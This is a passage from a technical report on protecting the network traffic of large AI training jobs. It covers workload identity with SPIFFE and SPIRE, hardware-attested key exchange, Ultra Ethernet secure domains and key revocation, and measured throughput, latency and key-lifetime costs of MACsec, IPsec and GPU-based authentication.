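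In *Ultra Ethernet driver introduction* (2025), a mailing list discussion, Linux developers considered how the kernel should represent these keys. One proposal would attach a security key to the network device and let several processes share it, while a separate object would hold the job's number and address. This fits a domain key well, but a key that several ranks share can't identify an individual rank.

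### Certificates for running programs

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity, which means giving verifiable names to running programs. SPIRE is its reference implementation. A SPIFFE ID for one training process might be

spiffe://train.example/job-7/rank-700

Here "train.example" is the trust domain, within which one authority issues names, and the operator chooses the rest. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) describes the checks that SPIRE makes before it issues a credential. In a training cluster, they would work like this:

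1. The operator registers the name with the SPIRE server, together with conditions called selectors. The process might have to run under a certain Kubernetes service account, from a container image with a certain hash.
2. A SPIRE agent on each machine proves to the server which machine it is running on. This is node attestation, and the proof can come from the cloud provider or from a TPM, a security chip in the machine.
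3. The training process asks the agent on its own machine for an identity.
4. The agent queries the operating system and Kubernetes about the process, and SPIRE compares the results with the selectors. This is workload attestation.
5. If they match, the agent gives the process a private key and a short-lived certificate that contains its SPIFFE ID. In SPIRE the certificate lasts an hour by default, and the agent renews it automatically.

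The process doesn't need a password in step 3. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains that this interface is unauthenticated by design and that the agent and the process must therefore be on the same machine. Requiring a password wouldn't help, because somebody would first have to deliver it securely to the right process. This design requires the operator to trust the agent and the operating system, since either could give a process's certificate to another program.

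Ranks 699 and 700 can now use their certificates to agree on a session key. They open a TLS connection in which each presents its certificate and signs the handshake with its private key. Each also checks that the other's certificate is for the expected rank, because a genuine certificate for rank 12 shouldn't allow a process to act as rank 700. Both ends can then derive additional keys from the TLS connection and use one to tag gradient chunks, which they send over RDMA as before.

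All ranks of a job usually run the same image under the same service account, so selectors based on these would give every rank the same SPIFFE ID. Each process could then prove that it belonged to job 7, but any process could claim to be rank 700. The operator can avoid this by running each rank in its own container and including the container's name in the selectors. If ranks share a container, the agent may have no reliable way to distinguish them, and a trusted launcher has to assign each rank's name.

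SPIRE also requires someone to run additional servers and certificate authorities. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for AI agents, objects to this and argues that issuing certificates takes too long for agents that exist only briefly. The delay should matter little to a training process that runs for days. *AIP* acknowledges that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for fixed workloads in Kubernetes clusters, and lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among SPIFFE's production users.

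### Binding a key to attested code

SPIRE's check of the program depends on what the machine's operating system reports, so an attacker who controls that system can get a certificate for altered code. An attested key exchange uses evidence signed by hardware instead. Suppose rank 700 runs in a confidential VM, whose memory the host can't read, and has generated a key pair there:

1. Rank 699 sends a fresh random number, N.
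2. Rank 700 requests an attestation report from the processor. The report contains measurements of the code in the VM and a field that the program can fill. Rank 700 puts H(public key ‖ N) in this field, where H is a hash function.
3. The processor signs the report with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. Rank 699 checks the signature, compares the measurements with the approved code, and recomputes the hash from N and the public key that it received.
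5. The two processes complete the handshake, for which rank 700 needs the matching private key.

The public key has to be in the hash. If the report contained only N, an impostor running altered code could forward N to a genuine machine, get a valid report from it, and send that report to rank 699 with the impostor's own public key. Rank 699 would accept the report, because it is fresh and describes approved code, and then agree on a session key with the impostor.

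Because the hash includes the public key, the relayed report doesn't match the impostor's key. The impostor could send the genuine machine's public key instead, but couldn't complete the handshake without the private key.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) also distinguishes weak designs, which bind only a random number, from stronger ones, which bind data such as the server's certificate. The attack works on clients as well as servers. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), a malicious client application relays the request for evidence to another machine that has the expected software. The proposed defence requires the evidence to come from the intended machine and application. In an all-reduce, both neighbours need this assurance, so each has to check the other.

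*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which binds the evidence to a single connection. In a full TLS 1.3 handshake, the server creates a temporary public value, Y, for the key agreement. TLSLatch puts

b = H(Encode(server-role tag, group, Y))

in the evidence, where "group" is the mathematical group that the two sides have chosen. The client calculates b from the Y that it received and compares the two values. Because Y is public, TLSLatch can do this without changing the TLS library or extracting a secret from it.

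The genuine machine must also not attest keys that aren't its own. If it signed evidence for any value it received, an impostor could submit a key and get valid evidence for it. TLSLatch therefore attests a value only if it belongs to an active TLS connection on the same machine. It relies on the approved kernel and TLS software inside the VM to generate that value properly.

Binding fails if the private key leaks. *TEE Anchor* considers physical attacks on the hardware and adds proof that the machine belongs to a trusted organisation, where outsiders presumably can't open it. This proof also helps in the more ordinary case where a machine rented by a stranger runs the approved training code and produces valid evidence.

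Attested code therefore still needs a name within the job. The certificate authority can check the evidence and then issue a certificate that ties the name "rank 700" to the same public key. For this to work, the private key has to stay inside the confidential VM, so an agent on the host shouldn't generate it.

Attesting an accelerator may not identify the training program it runs. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) added attestation to a Graphcore chip whose compiled program determines all its data transfers. The attestation can therefore cover both the chip and its task, and the data's owner can check it before releasing the keys. The protection slowed training by less than 5 percent on a development board, though the prototype didn't encrypt links between accelerators.

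Vaswani and colleagues point out that software on the host controls what runs on a GPU. Evidence about the GPU therefore has to be combined with evidence about that software. NVIDIA's preview for federated learning combines an AMD confidential VM with an H100 or Blackwell GPU and verifies the environment before releasing the model to a client. It also disables logins to the VM, which makes it harder to change the code after the check. Attestation of a NIC through TDISP covers the card's firmware and configuration but doesn't establish which rank is using the card.

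### One job from start to finish

Suppose job 7 has 1,024 ranks on 128 machines, each with eight accelerators and eight NICs. Ranks 0 to 7 run on the first machine, ranks 8 to 15 on the second, and so on, so rank 700 runs on the 88th.

Once the scheduler has chosen the machines, the launcher registers 1,024 names with SPIRE, one for each rank. It ties each name to the agent on the machine where that rank will run. An attacker who takes over one agent therefore puts only eight names at risk, instead of all 1,024 if any agent could issue any name in the job.

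Each name also includes an attempt number, as in job-7/rank-700/attempt-1. SPIFFE IDs normally stay the same when a program restarts, which suits a web service, but in a training job this would give a replacement process the same name as the failed one. The attempt number lets other ranks tell the two apart.

The processes then get their certificates, and the launcher sends every rank a signed list of the current members. What happens next depends on where the job's tags end:

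- **Tags between training processes:** in a ring, each process agrees on a key with each of its two neighbours. The job has 1,024 session keys, compared with 523,776 if every pair of processes needed one.
- **Tags between NICs:** the management service creates a domain for the job and sends the domain key to all 1,024 NICs. The launcher gives the job a JobID and tells the driver on each machine which processes belong to it.

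During training, rank 700's accelerator fails, and the launcher starts a replacement on a spare machine. The launcher deletes the old registration, registers the replacement as attempt-2 and sends out a new member list. Ranks 699 and 701 delete their session keys for attempt-1, check the new certificate and agree on new keys with the replacement. The other 1,021 surviving ranks keep their keys.

The old certificate may still be valid for up to an hour. Ranks 699 and 701 reject it because they now accept only certificates for attempt-2. A storage server that checks only whether the certificate belongs to job 7 would still accept it, so an intruder with the old private key might be able to alter a checkpoint. The operator has to send the new list to every service the job uses, or make the certificates expire sooner.

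If the operator instead replaces the whole machine, which holds ranks 696 to 703, the ring needs nine new keys: seven between the replaced ranks and one at each end. Many training programs restart every process from a checkpoint after a failure, and all neighbours may then agree on new session keys anyway. The restart does not change a domain key stored in the NICs.

The operator must decide separately what to do with the domain key. If only the accelerator has broken, the operator can erase the old NIC's copy of the key and leave the domain as it is. The replacement NIC then receives the same key. If it also takes over the old NIC's identifier, it needs a new epoch number, because otherwise it could repeat the old NIC's nonces.

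If the old card may be compromised, every remaining member needs a new key. Members accept both keys during the transition, so somebody with the old key can still forge packets. After a suspected theft, the operator should keep the transition short, even if some packets in transit are lost and the NICs have to resend them.

The specification lets members derive the new key from instructions instead of receiving it, but they must not derive it from only the old key and public values, because the removed card could do the same. The management service can also create a new domain without that card and move the others there.

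| Scheme | Keys to replace or delete when rank 700 is revoked | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec on every link | None, unless the machine itself is no longer trusted | The switches connected to that machine |
| IPsec between gateways | None, because the gateways don't identify ranks | Nobody |
| Tags between processes, with keys between ring neighbours | 2 | Ranks 699 and 701 |
| Tags between processes, with a key for every pair | 1,023 | Every other rank |
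| Ultra Ethernet domain key | 1, shared by the whole domain | Every NIC in the domain |

With a key for every pair, each of the other ranks has to delete the key it shares with rank 700 but keeps the 1,022 keys it shares with the rest. If rank 12 misses the notice, the old key endangers only its traffic with rank 700. If a NIC misses a domain key change, it can no longer exchange packets with the others once they stop accepting the old key. Until they stop accepting it, a forger can use the old key to impersonate any member.

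An operator can limit the effect of a group key by creating a new domain for every run. The consortium also lets administrators save time by keeping a domain's state between runs, but then a card that left after the previous run may still have a working key.

### Weak points between the name and the key

RDMA setup can undo much of this work. If the training processes don't authenticate the TCP exchange that sets up the connection, an attacker can reply in place of rank 700 and give rank 699 the details of another connection. If the attacker's NIC belongs to the same secure domain, its packets will have valid tags, and rank 699 will have an authenticated connection to the wrong process.

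The processes can prevent this by exchanging the details over the TLS connection they used to check each other's ranks. NCCL's TLS option uses one secret for the whole job, so it keeps outsiders out but doesn't stop one rank from impersonating another.

A NIC that several jobs share must reliably keep their keys separate. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium requires the sending NIC to support tying a secure domain to the JobIDs that may use it. If two jobs use the same domain, this rule doesn't separate their keys, and the receiver has to rely on the JobID. Separate domains are safer for jobs that belong to different customers.

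The JobID alone doesn't prove identity, so the specification requires a privileged part of the sending system, such as the NIC, to insert or check both the JobID and the source address. On virtual machines, only the hypervisor, the software that runs them, may control these fields. The consortium recommends leaving control to a separate provisioning system, if there is one, in case an attacker takes over the hypervisor.

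The rank field has weaker protection because software under the user's control may set it. Rank 12 could therefore put 700 in the field without breaking into the NIC. Training software needs the field to match messages to buffers, but it shouldn't treat the field as evidence of who sent an update.

An optional fallback for endpoints without a JobID is even weaker. It gives them all the same number, 16,777,215, and takes their rank from an environment variable. This may be useful on a test system, but on a shared cluster unrelated jobs could share that number.

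Addresses and hardware identifiers can also end up attached to the wrong workload. In InfiniBand, each node and port has a 64-bit identifier that the hardware maintains, which NVIDIA says helps restrict impersonation. But the identifier stays with the equipment, so when rank 700 moves to a spare machine, its identifier changes, and the original machine, once repaired, may bring the old one into another job. An IP address can pass to a new user in the same way. A receiver that still associates the old address with rank 700 may then trust the wrong program.

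Whoever controls the scheduler can often get a genuine certificate for the wrong process. SPIRE's agents get their information about containers from Kubernetes, so an attacker with enough control over Kubernetes could start a container that meets all the selectors for rank 700. A selector for the image hash would exclude altered images, but the attacker could still run the approved image with different settings or training data. Hardware attestation would reveal this only if its measurements also covered the settings and data.

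A compromised certificate authority is more dangerous because it can issue a certificate for any rank to any key without starting a container. Ranks can limit the damage by checking the attestation evidence themselves, since the authority can't forge the processor's signature. A log of all issued certificates would also help, because two different keys for job-7/rank-700/attempt-2 should prompt an investigation. The management service of a secure domain has comparable power because it can give the domain key to an extra NIC, and existing members can't tell from the key how many others have it.

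When a job runs at several sites, each site can run its own certificate authority and accept another site's certificates only for names in that site's trust domain. SPIRE supports this kind of federation. An attacker who takes over site A's authority still can't issue names for site B. Ultra Ethernet doesn't currently address communication between separately administered networks, so two companies that want to share a secure domain have to agree on who runs its management service and whom it may admit.

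## What authentication costs at terabit rates

Authentication adds bytes to each packet, takes computing time, delays delivery and requires regular key changes. The extra bytes rarely use more than a few percent of a link's capacity. The computation takes almost no time in a dedicated circuit, but in unsuitable software it can take longer than the training itself.

Most examples here use a link that carries 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) per second in each direction. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.3 Release Notes* (2026) list support for lanes of 200 gigabits per second, and eight such lanes make a port of this speed.

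### Extra bytes

The table shows what each scheme adds to an IP packet of 1,500 bytes, the usual Ethernet maximum, and to one of 4,096 bytes.

| Scheme | What it adds | Extra bytes | On 1,500 bytes | On 4,096 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Header of 8 or 16, tag of 16 | 24 or 32 | 1.6% or 2.1% | 0.6% or 0.8% |
| IPsec (ESP) in tunnel mode | Outer IP header of 20, ESP header of 8, nonce of 8, padding and trailer of 4, tag of 16 | 56 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
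| Ultra Ethernet security layer (TSS) | Header of 12 or 16, tag of 16 | 28 or 32 | 1.9% or 2.1% | 0.7% or 0.8% |

(The ESP row assumes AES-GCM and IPv4. An outer IPv6 header adds 20 more bytes.)

With 4,096-byte packets, ESP would take up about 22 of the link's 1,600 gigabits per second. If the network cards (NICs) use TSS and the gateways also use ESP, each packet grows by 84 to 88 bytes, or about 2 percent. Authentication tags sent between training processes add almost nothing because each one can cover a chunk of several megabytes.

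MACsec's overhead takes up a much larger share of the link when packets are small. Cheng and colleagues report that it reduces the usable share to 72.4 percent for 64-byte frames, which follows from the table's figures. Ethernet needs another 20 bytes around each frame for a start signal and a gap, so a 64-byte frame takes up 84 bytes of the link. MACsec raises that to 116 bytes, and 84 divided by 116 is 72.4 percent. Cheng and colleagues want more than 95 percent for AI data centres, which MACsec achieves for frames of about 590 bytes or more. Gradient packets are normally well above that size.

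Even a small percentage overhead can cause trouble if it pushes packets over a size limit. In an ESP tunnel, a 1,500-byte packet grows to 1,556 bytes. If the route between the sites accepts only 1,500 bytes, the gateway has to discard the packet or split it, which doubles the number of packets. The operator can avoid this by allowing larger packets between the sites or by making the NICs send slightly smaller ones.

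### Processor cores, GPUs and network cards

An update for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, which the link can carry in 0.7 seconds. To keep up, the sending site has to compute tags over 200 gigabytes every second. The receiving site has to check them at the same rate, and a site that sends and receives at once has to do both.

Chrapek and colleagues measured the encryption speed of HEAR, their system for summing encrypted gradients in the network, on one core of an Intel Xeon E5-2695 v4. HEAR uses AES to generate random numbers but computes no authentication tags, so AES-GCM would run slower than AES alone on the same core. Lee, Wang and colleagues ran full AES-GCM on a server processor with the OpenSSL library in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). They also cite a higher figure from NVIDIA for its own software.

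The best evidence for GPUs comes from Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system for hashing models in GPU memory. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, Sentry hashed a 1.6-billion-parameter model up to 269 times as fast as ordinary CPU software, which took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. If both maximums are for the same hash function and each parameter takes four bytes, the GPU hashed 6.4 gigabytes in about 0.1 seconds, or 67 gigabytes per second.

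The last two rows of the table come from MACsec tests on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a programmable network card (DPU). Cano Aguilera, Rubio Garcia and colleagues ran the tests between two servers and reported them in *First Demonstration of 200 Gbps Regime Line-Rate Quantum-Secure MACsec Optical Links* (2026).

| Hardware and task | Speed, GB/s | Number needed for 200 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| One Xeon core, SHA-1 in HEAR | Under 1 | More than 200 |
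| Processor, AES-GCM, as measured by Lee and colleagues | 1.82 | 110 |
| Processor, AES-GCM, NVIDIA's figure | 4 | 50 |
| One Xeon core, AES in HEAR, without tags | 9 to encrypt, 18 to decrypt | 23 or 12 |
| One RTX A6000, tree hash | About 67 | 3 |
| One BlueField-3, MACsec, packets of about 1,000 bytes | 11.7 | 18 |
| One BlueField-3, MACsec, packets above 8,000 bytes | 24.5 | 9 |

A job that needs no secrecy can use GMAC, which computes an AES-GCM tag but leaves the data unencrypted. This avoids nearly all the AES work, but the tag calculation must still cover every byte.

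Software encryption also uses a lot of power. Chrapek and colleagues cite 275 picojoules per bit for AES on a processor. At 1.6 terabits per second, that comes to 440 watts for one direction.

Whether GPUs can do the hashing depends on how many share it. If 1,024 GPUs at a site split the 1.6-terabit link's traffic equally, each has to hash about 0.2 gigabytes per second, or 0.3 percent of what the A6000 can do. But inside the site, a GPU with its own 400-gigabit NIC can send 50 gigabytes per second while receiving another 50, and hashing all of that would take more than one A6000 per GPU. Process-level tags therefore need little GPU compute for traffic between sites but a lot for the much larger traffic within them, which the NICs are better placed to authenticate.

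Signing adds little to the time spent hashing. Sentry takes 8.94 milliseconds to sign a digest on the GPU. Hashing 140 gigabytes on one A6000 would take about 2.1 seconds, so a single signature would add 0.4 percent.

With buckets of 25 mebibytes (MiB), the same update has about 5,300 buckets, and signing them one after another on that GPU would take 48 seconds. A GPU can do many similar calculations at once but is slow at a single signature. An ordinary CPU core can make thousands of Ed25519 signatures per second, and copying a 32-byte digest to it takes hardly any time. The GPU should therefore compute the hashes, and the CPU should sign them.

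### MACsec measurements and vendor claims

In the tests by Cano Aguilera and colleagues, each server had two BlueField-3 cards with 200-gigabit connections, and optical links ran between them through a switch. Without encryption, packets of about 1,000 bytes were enough to fill the link. The table compares MACsec in the Linux kernel with MACsec on the cards.

| Packet size | Linux kernel | DPU |
|---|---|---|
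| Small | 0.3 Gb/s | 2 Gb/s |
| About 1,000 bytes | 5 Gb/s | 93.4 Gb/s |
| Above 8,000 bytes | 13 Gb/s | 196 Gb/s |

In Chrapek and colleagues' test, a single core encrypted 72 gigabits per second with AES, while a whole server running MACsec in the kernel reached only 13. Handling the packets therefore seems to take more processor time than encrypting them. Moving the work to the network cards also cut the server's processor load from 81 to 45 percent.

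Packet handling limits the DPU too. With packets of about 1,000 bytes, it processed nearly 12 million per second. Filling a 200-gigabit link with 4,096-byte packets takes only 6 million per second, so the DPU would probably come close to full speed at that size, though Cano Aguilera and colleagues don't give a result for it. Several of them work for NVIDIA, which makes the DPU.

Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that IPsec and TLS also couldn't keep up with links above 100 gigabits per second, using less than 70 percent of the links' capacity with 1,400-byte packets. The bytes that IPsec's ESP protocol adds to each packet would account for only about 4 percentage points of that loss. The rest must come from processing, and Cheng and colleagues note that most implementations ran in software.

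Vendors say that newer chips have solved this problem. Cisco claims that its P200 routing chip encrypts at full speed, which would be enough to cover 32 links of 1.6 terabits. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* describes a 1.6-terabit TSS circuit for NICs, with separate paths for incoming and outgoing packets. One such circuit would do the work of nine BlueField-3 cards. Neither product page gives test results.

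Independent testing lags behind the products. EANTC, a test laboratory in Berlin, brought together equipment from twelve vendors in early 2026. It had wanted to test AI networks more thoroughly but found it was too early, because Ultra Ethernet requires major hardware changes (EANTC, 2026). The lab plans to expand these tests next year.

Buyers can already test MACsec themselves. Keysight's *Network Traffic Generator* page advertises equipment that can test it at up to 800 gigabits per second, and VIAVI also sells a MACsec test system. A useful test would include small packets, since the BlueField-3 results show how misleading a figure for large packets can be.

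### Added delay

MACsec adds more than 100 nanoseconds of delay at 400 gigabits per second, according to Cheng and colleagues. Light travels about 20 metres through optical fibre in 100 nanoseconds. On a 1,000-kilometre route, where the signal takes 5 milliseconds each way, the extra delay makes no practical difference.

The latency MACsec adds matters more inside a cluster, where a message may cross four links, from a NIC through three switches to another NIC. Using MACsec on every link delays each such message by at least 0.4 microseconds. A ring all-reduce among 1,000 processes needs 1,998 transfers in sequence, so the added latency totals about 0.8 milliseconds.

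This delay is 0.1 percent of the 0.8 seconds that a 20-gigabyte update takes at 400 gigabits per second. It would be substantial for a single 25 MiB bucket, which takes only about one millisecond to transmit. But such a long ring would already be a poor choice for a single bucket, because it has 1,998 ordinary network delays of a few microseconds each.

Tags between training processes can add a longer wait, because the receiver needs a whole 4 MiB chunk before it can check the tag, and a chunk takes about a thousand times as long to arrive as a 4,096-byte packet. With a large update, the receiver can hide most of this delay by checking one chunk while the next arrives. In the 1,000-process ring, each transfer of a 20-gigabyte update carries 20 megabytes, or about five chunks, which is enough to overlap. With a 25 MiB bucket, each transfer carries only 26 kilobytes, so there is nothing to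 overlap, and the fixed time needed to start each check becomes important.

MACsec's delay can also vary and differ between the two directions, as EANTC's *PTP over MACsec* explains. This disturbs the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which synchronises clocks over a network and assumes the delay on a link is constant. Only two vendors supported PTP over MACsec in that year's test. All-reduce doesn't depend on constant delays, but an operator who compares timestamps from different machines should check the clocks after turning MACsec on.

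### How long a key lasts

A 1.6-terabit link carries about 49 million 4,096-byte packets per second. At that rate, the counters and key limits in MACsec and Ultra Ethernet last very different lengths of time:

| Counter or limit | Packets | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra Ethernet, strictest limit for one key | 2^27 | 2.7 seconds |
| Ultra Ethernet, packets before a connection must close | About 2 billion | 41 seconds |
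| MACsec, 32-bit packet number | 2^32 | 88 seconds |
| Ultra Ethernet, loosest limit for one key | 2^34.5 | 8.3 minutes |
| Ultra Ethernet, 48-bit packet counter | 2^48 | 67 days |
| MACsec, 64-bit packet number | 2^64 | 12,000 years |

With 32-bit packet numbers, two MACsec ports would have to change keys at least every 88 seconds to avoid repeating a nonce, so MACsec also has 64-bit packet numbers for fast links. ESP has an optional 64-bit sequence number too.

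An attacker's chance of breaking AES-GCM grows with the number of packets that use the same key, so designers also limit how many packets each key protects, based on how much risk they accept. This limit applies even if a longer counter would last 12,000 years. Hoefler and colleagues give a range of 2^27 to 2^34.5 packets for Ultra Ethernet, depending on whether the analysis considers one user or many.

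The limit applies to each key, no matter how many NICs use it. This is a problem in direct mode, where every NIC in a domain encrypts with the same key. Suppose 1,024 NICs each send at 400 gigabits per second. Together they send 12.5 billion packets per second, so they would reach the loosest limit in about two seconds and the strictest in 11 milliseconds. The management service would have to send new keys to all 1,024 NICs at least that often.

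Cluster mode avoids this because each sender has its own key, which changes automatically. In the specification's example, the key would change about every 88 seconds on a 1.6-terabit link. To stay within the strictest limit, the operator would have to choose lower bits of the counter so that the key changes every few seconds. For a large job that sends at full speed, these automatic key changes are a stronger argument for cluster mode than any difference in computation.

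Changing a key can also interrupt traffic. During a normal MACsec key change, both ports briefly accept the old and the new key. Keysight's *MACsec Hardware Testing* (2020) recommends checking this changeover with different frame sizes and loads.

Early products had faults in changing keys. In tests by Keysight (2021), one fault delayed the switch to a new key by six seconds, long enough to lose traffic if the old key's packet numbers ran out in the meantime. At 49 million packets per second, a port uses about 7 percent of its 32-bit numbers in six seconds, so it would have to request the new key while at least that share remained. With the smallest frames, all the numbers would run out in 2.5 seconds, so requesting the key early could not make up for the delay.

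Another device stopped sending key agreement messages when frames smaller than 128 bytes arrived at full speed, then lost its key session and the traffic that depended on it. Keysight sells equipment for finding such faults, and vendors may since have fixed these two. Both faults appear only under load, so an operator who tests MACsec on a quiet link would miss them.

### Slowdowns in training on protected GPUs

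Lee and colleagues studied how much encryption and authentication tags slow data-parallel training when each GPU runs as a trusted execution environment, which protects its memory from the rest of the machine. They assume an attacker can tamper with the links between GPUs, so each GPU has to encrypt and tag every message it sends to another GPU.

In a ring all-reduce among n GPUs, each GPU sends and receives 2(n − 1) messages. If a training step has k separate all-reduces, each GPU therefore performs

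4k(n − 1)

cryptographic operations per step, counting encryption with tagging as one operation and decryption with checking as another. ResNet-50, an image model, has 5 all-reduces per step, which gives 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT2-XL, a language model, has 142, which gives 1,704.

The tests covered two ResNet image models, two sizes of the language model BERT and two of GPT-2. On two GPUs, protection made a training step take from 1.97 times as long (ResNet-50) to 16.78 times as long (GPT2-Large). On four GPUs, steps took 3.29 to 42.36 times as long, with an average of 8.68. On eight, the average was 16, and GPT2-XL steps took 81.8 times as long.

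These slowdowns come mostly from the number of operations. Going from two to eight GPUs increases the data each GPU sends in a ring by only 75 percent, but it multiplies the number of operations by seven. Lee and colleagues confirmed the effect by raising PyTorch's bucket size for GPT2-XL to 400 megabytes, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. The cryptography for each transfer took only 60 percent longer, so the total time spent on cryptography fell by 90 percent.

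Larger buckets stopped helping beyond that point. At 800 megabytes, the number of transfers fell only to 8, but each took 2.69 times as long as with the default. Larger buckets also leave less time to send gradients while the GPU is still computing others. Even with the best setting, GPT2-XL still took 1.62 times as long as unprotected training on two GPUs and about three times as long on four.

These figures may not apply directly to a real cluster. NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU encryption code. Training times with this code were within 16 percent of those on a real protected H100 for the ResNet models and within about 1 percent for the language models. But that comparison used a single GPU, so it didn't test the overhead of messages between GPUs.

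Their GPT-2 models also processed only one example per GPU at a time because memory was limited, which makes each step's computation unusually short and the communication look worse by comparison. Finally, they treat AES-GCM's tag as a chain of multiplications that a GPU must do in order, and split the chain into separately tagged pieces. A GPU can also divide the work for a single tag among many threads by calculating powers of the secret multiplier in advance, so better code might well be faster.

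Protection added much less time with fully sharded training, which divides the model's parameters among the GPUs and uses fewer exchanges. On two GPUs, protection increased GPT2-XL's training time by 21 percent. A tree all-reduce, in which GPUs in the middle combine updates from those below them, took 1.81 times as long as a ring all-reduce because the middle GPUs had to do more of the cryptography.

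Training across several machines has another bottleneck, because in this design the data leaves each machine through the protected processor. NVIDIA gives a speed of 4 gigabytes per second for AES-GCM on that processor, which is 32 gigabits per second, or 8 percent of the speed of a 400-gigabit NIC. At that rate, a 140-gigabyte update would take 35 seconds.

### Lower overhead in HEAR

HEAR's results are much better, partly because it overlaps encryption with communication. Chrapek and colleagues ran it on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer with a 100-gigabit network and two 18-core processors in each machine. With 16 MiB messages, HEAR reached about 80 percent of the normal all-reduce speed, and this held up to 1,152 processes on 32 machines.

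When HEAR encrypted a whole 16 MiB message before sending it, it reached 67 percent of normal speed. Dividing the message into 128 KiB blocks, and encrypting one while the network carried another, raised this to 86 percent. Speed was 42 percent of normal with 4 KiB blocks and 52 percent with 4 MiB blocks, because small blocks incur the fixed overhead too many times and large ones leave too little encryption and transmission to overlap. The best size would differ on other hardware, but the same trade-off applies to the chunks in a process-level scheme.

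In simulations of complete training steps, HEAR increased the time per step by 3 percent for GPT-3, by 11 and 17 percent for two other models, and by 31 percent for ResNet-152, where all-reduce was the only communication. The GPT-3 simulation used 384 processes and the others used 256.

These overheads are for encryption without authentication tags, so operators can't use the 80 percent figure to estimate the overhead of integrity protection.

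### Frequent and rare exchanges

Some jobs exchange updates after every training step, while others let each site train alone for many steps first. An update takes the same number of bytes either way, so each exchange costs the same to authenticate. The share of training time is very different:

extra time = A / (H·T + U/B)

A is the time that authentication adds to one exchange, H is the number of steps between exchanges, and T is the computing time per step. U is the size of the update and B is the speed of the link, so U/B is the normal transfer time. A equals U·c + f, where c is the added time per byte and f is the fixed time added per exchange. The formula assumes that training stops during the exchange.

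The 140-gigabyte update used earlier takes 0.7 seconds to transfer, and each step takes 5 seconds of computing. The table compares three ways to authenticate the update. IPsec in hardware adds only the time needed to send its extra bytes, about 0.01 seconds. Hashing on one A6000 takes 2.1 seconds, and AES-GCM in software at 4 gigabytes per second takes 35 seconds. Other hardware at each site checks the incoming update at the same time.

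| Steps between exchanges | IPsec in hardware | Hashing on one GPU | AES-GCM in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 37% | 614% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 500 | Under 0.001% | 0.08% | 1.4% |

With an exchange after every step, the software method would make training take about seven times as long. Exchanging updates every 500 steps, or about every 42 minutes, would reduce the added training time to 1.4 percent, and a site could then tag its updates on ordinary servers instead of buying special hardware. But exchanging updates less often can also change how well the model learns, so an operator would be unlikely to do it just to reduce the overhead of authentication.

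If the sites continue training during an exchange, authentication adds no training time unless tagging, sending and checking together take longer than the training steps between exchanges. It still uses processors and power, and it delays the updates that sites receive from one another.

Exchanging updates less often also makes keys last longer. The 140-gigabyte update fills about 34 million packets of 4,096 bytes, so even Ultra Ethernet's strictest limit allows nearly four updates per key. With one exchange every 500 steps, a key that would last 2.7 seconds at full speed lasts about 2.7 hours.
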